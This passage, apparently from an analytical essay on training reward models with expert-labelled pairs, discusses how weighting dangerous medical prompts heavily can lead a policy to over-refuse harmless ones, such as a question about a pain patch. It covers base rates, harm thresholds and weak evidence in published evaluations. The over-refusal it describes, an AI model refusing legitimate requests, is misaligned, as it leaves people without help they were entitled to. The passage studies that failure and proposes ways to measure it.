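Weighting dangerous prompts heavily could make the policy refuse harmless ones. If the experts' pairs are all about emergencies and the cautious answer nearly always wins, a reward model may learn to score cautious answers higher whenever someone mentions medicine. If the son asks whether his father needs a new patch after the old one came off in the shower, a refusal could leave the father in pain.

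Suppose 40% of a classifier's training examples are violations, as in Google's curated set, but only 1% of real cases are. A case that would be 50% likely to be a violation in the training data is only about 1.5% likely to be one in real use. Unless the classifier is corrected for this difference, it will raise many false alarms. The 1.5% figure assumes that the examples within each category are typical, which they weren't in Google's set.

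Whether that is too many depends on the harm weight from the allocation rule. If missing a dangerous case is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary warning, caution is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above about 1%, so acting at 1.5% is reasonable. If an unnecessary refusal is ten times as bad as that warning, the threshold for refusing rises to about 9%. Refusing can itself be the high-stakes failure on some prompts, because someone in a crisis may experience a refusal as dismissive and may be left without a route to help, as Jafari and colleagues point out.

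Direct evidence about over-refusal is limited. The safety scores in OpenAI's addendum measure only whether the model avoided disallowed content, so a model that refused every request could score 100%. On the addendum's test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%, which gives no sign that the model had become more reluctant to answer. But these questions rarely resemble an emergency, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

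The May 2026 update is more relevant. OpenAI compared everyday conversations with and without the safety summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. This is evidence that the summaries don't make everyday conversations much worse overall. But the comparison didn't test the effect of giving more expert labels to dangerous prompts, and it could easily miss a problem that affects only a few conversations. If the summaries spoiled 1% of everyday chats, a comparison of 1,000 would include only about ten of them.

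The team can measure the problem more directly with harmless prompts that look dangerous, like the question about the patch that came off. These belong in the training data too. About 60% of the ads in Google's curated set were harmless, and the method had picked many of them because they resembled violations. Experts could similarly label pairs where a direct, helpful answer should be preferred to a refusal. By the same arithmetic as for dangerous answers, if the policy wrongly refuses 5% of these look-alikes, testing 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal. Ordinary annotators can spot most refusals without a doctor.
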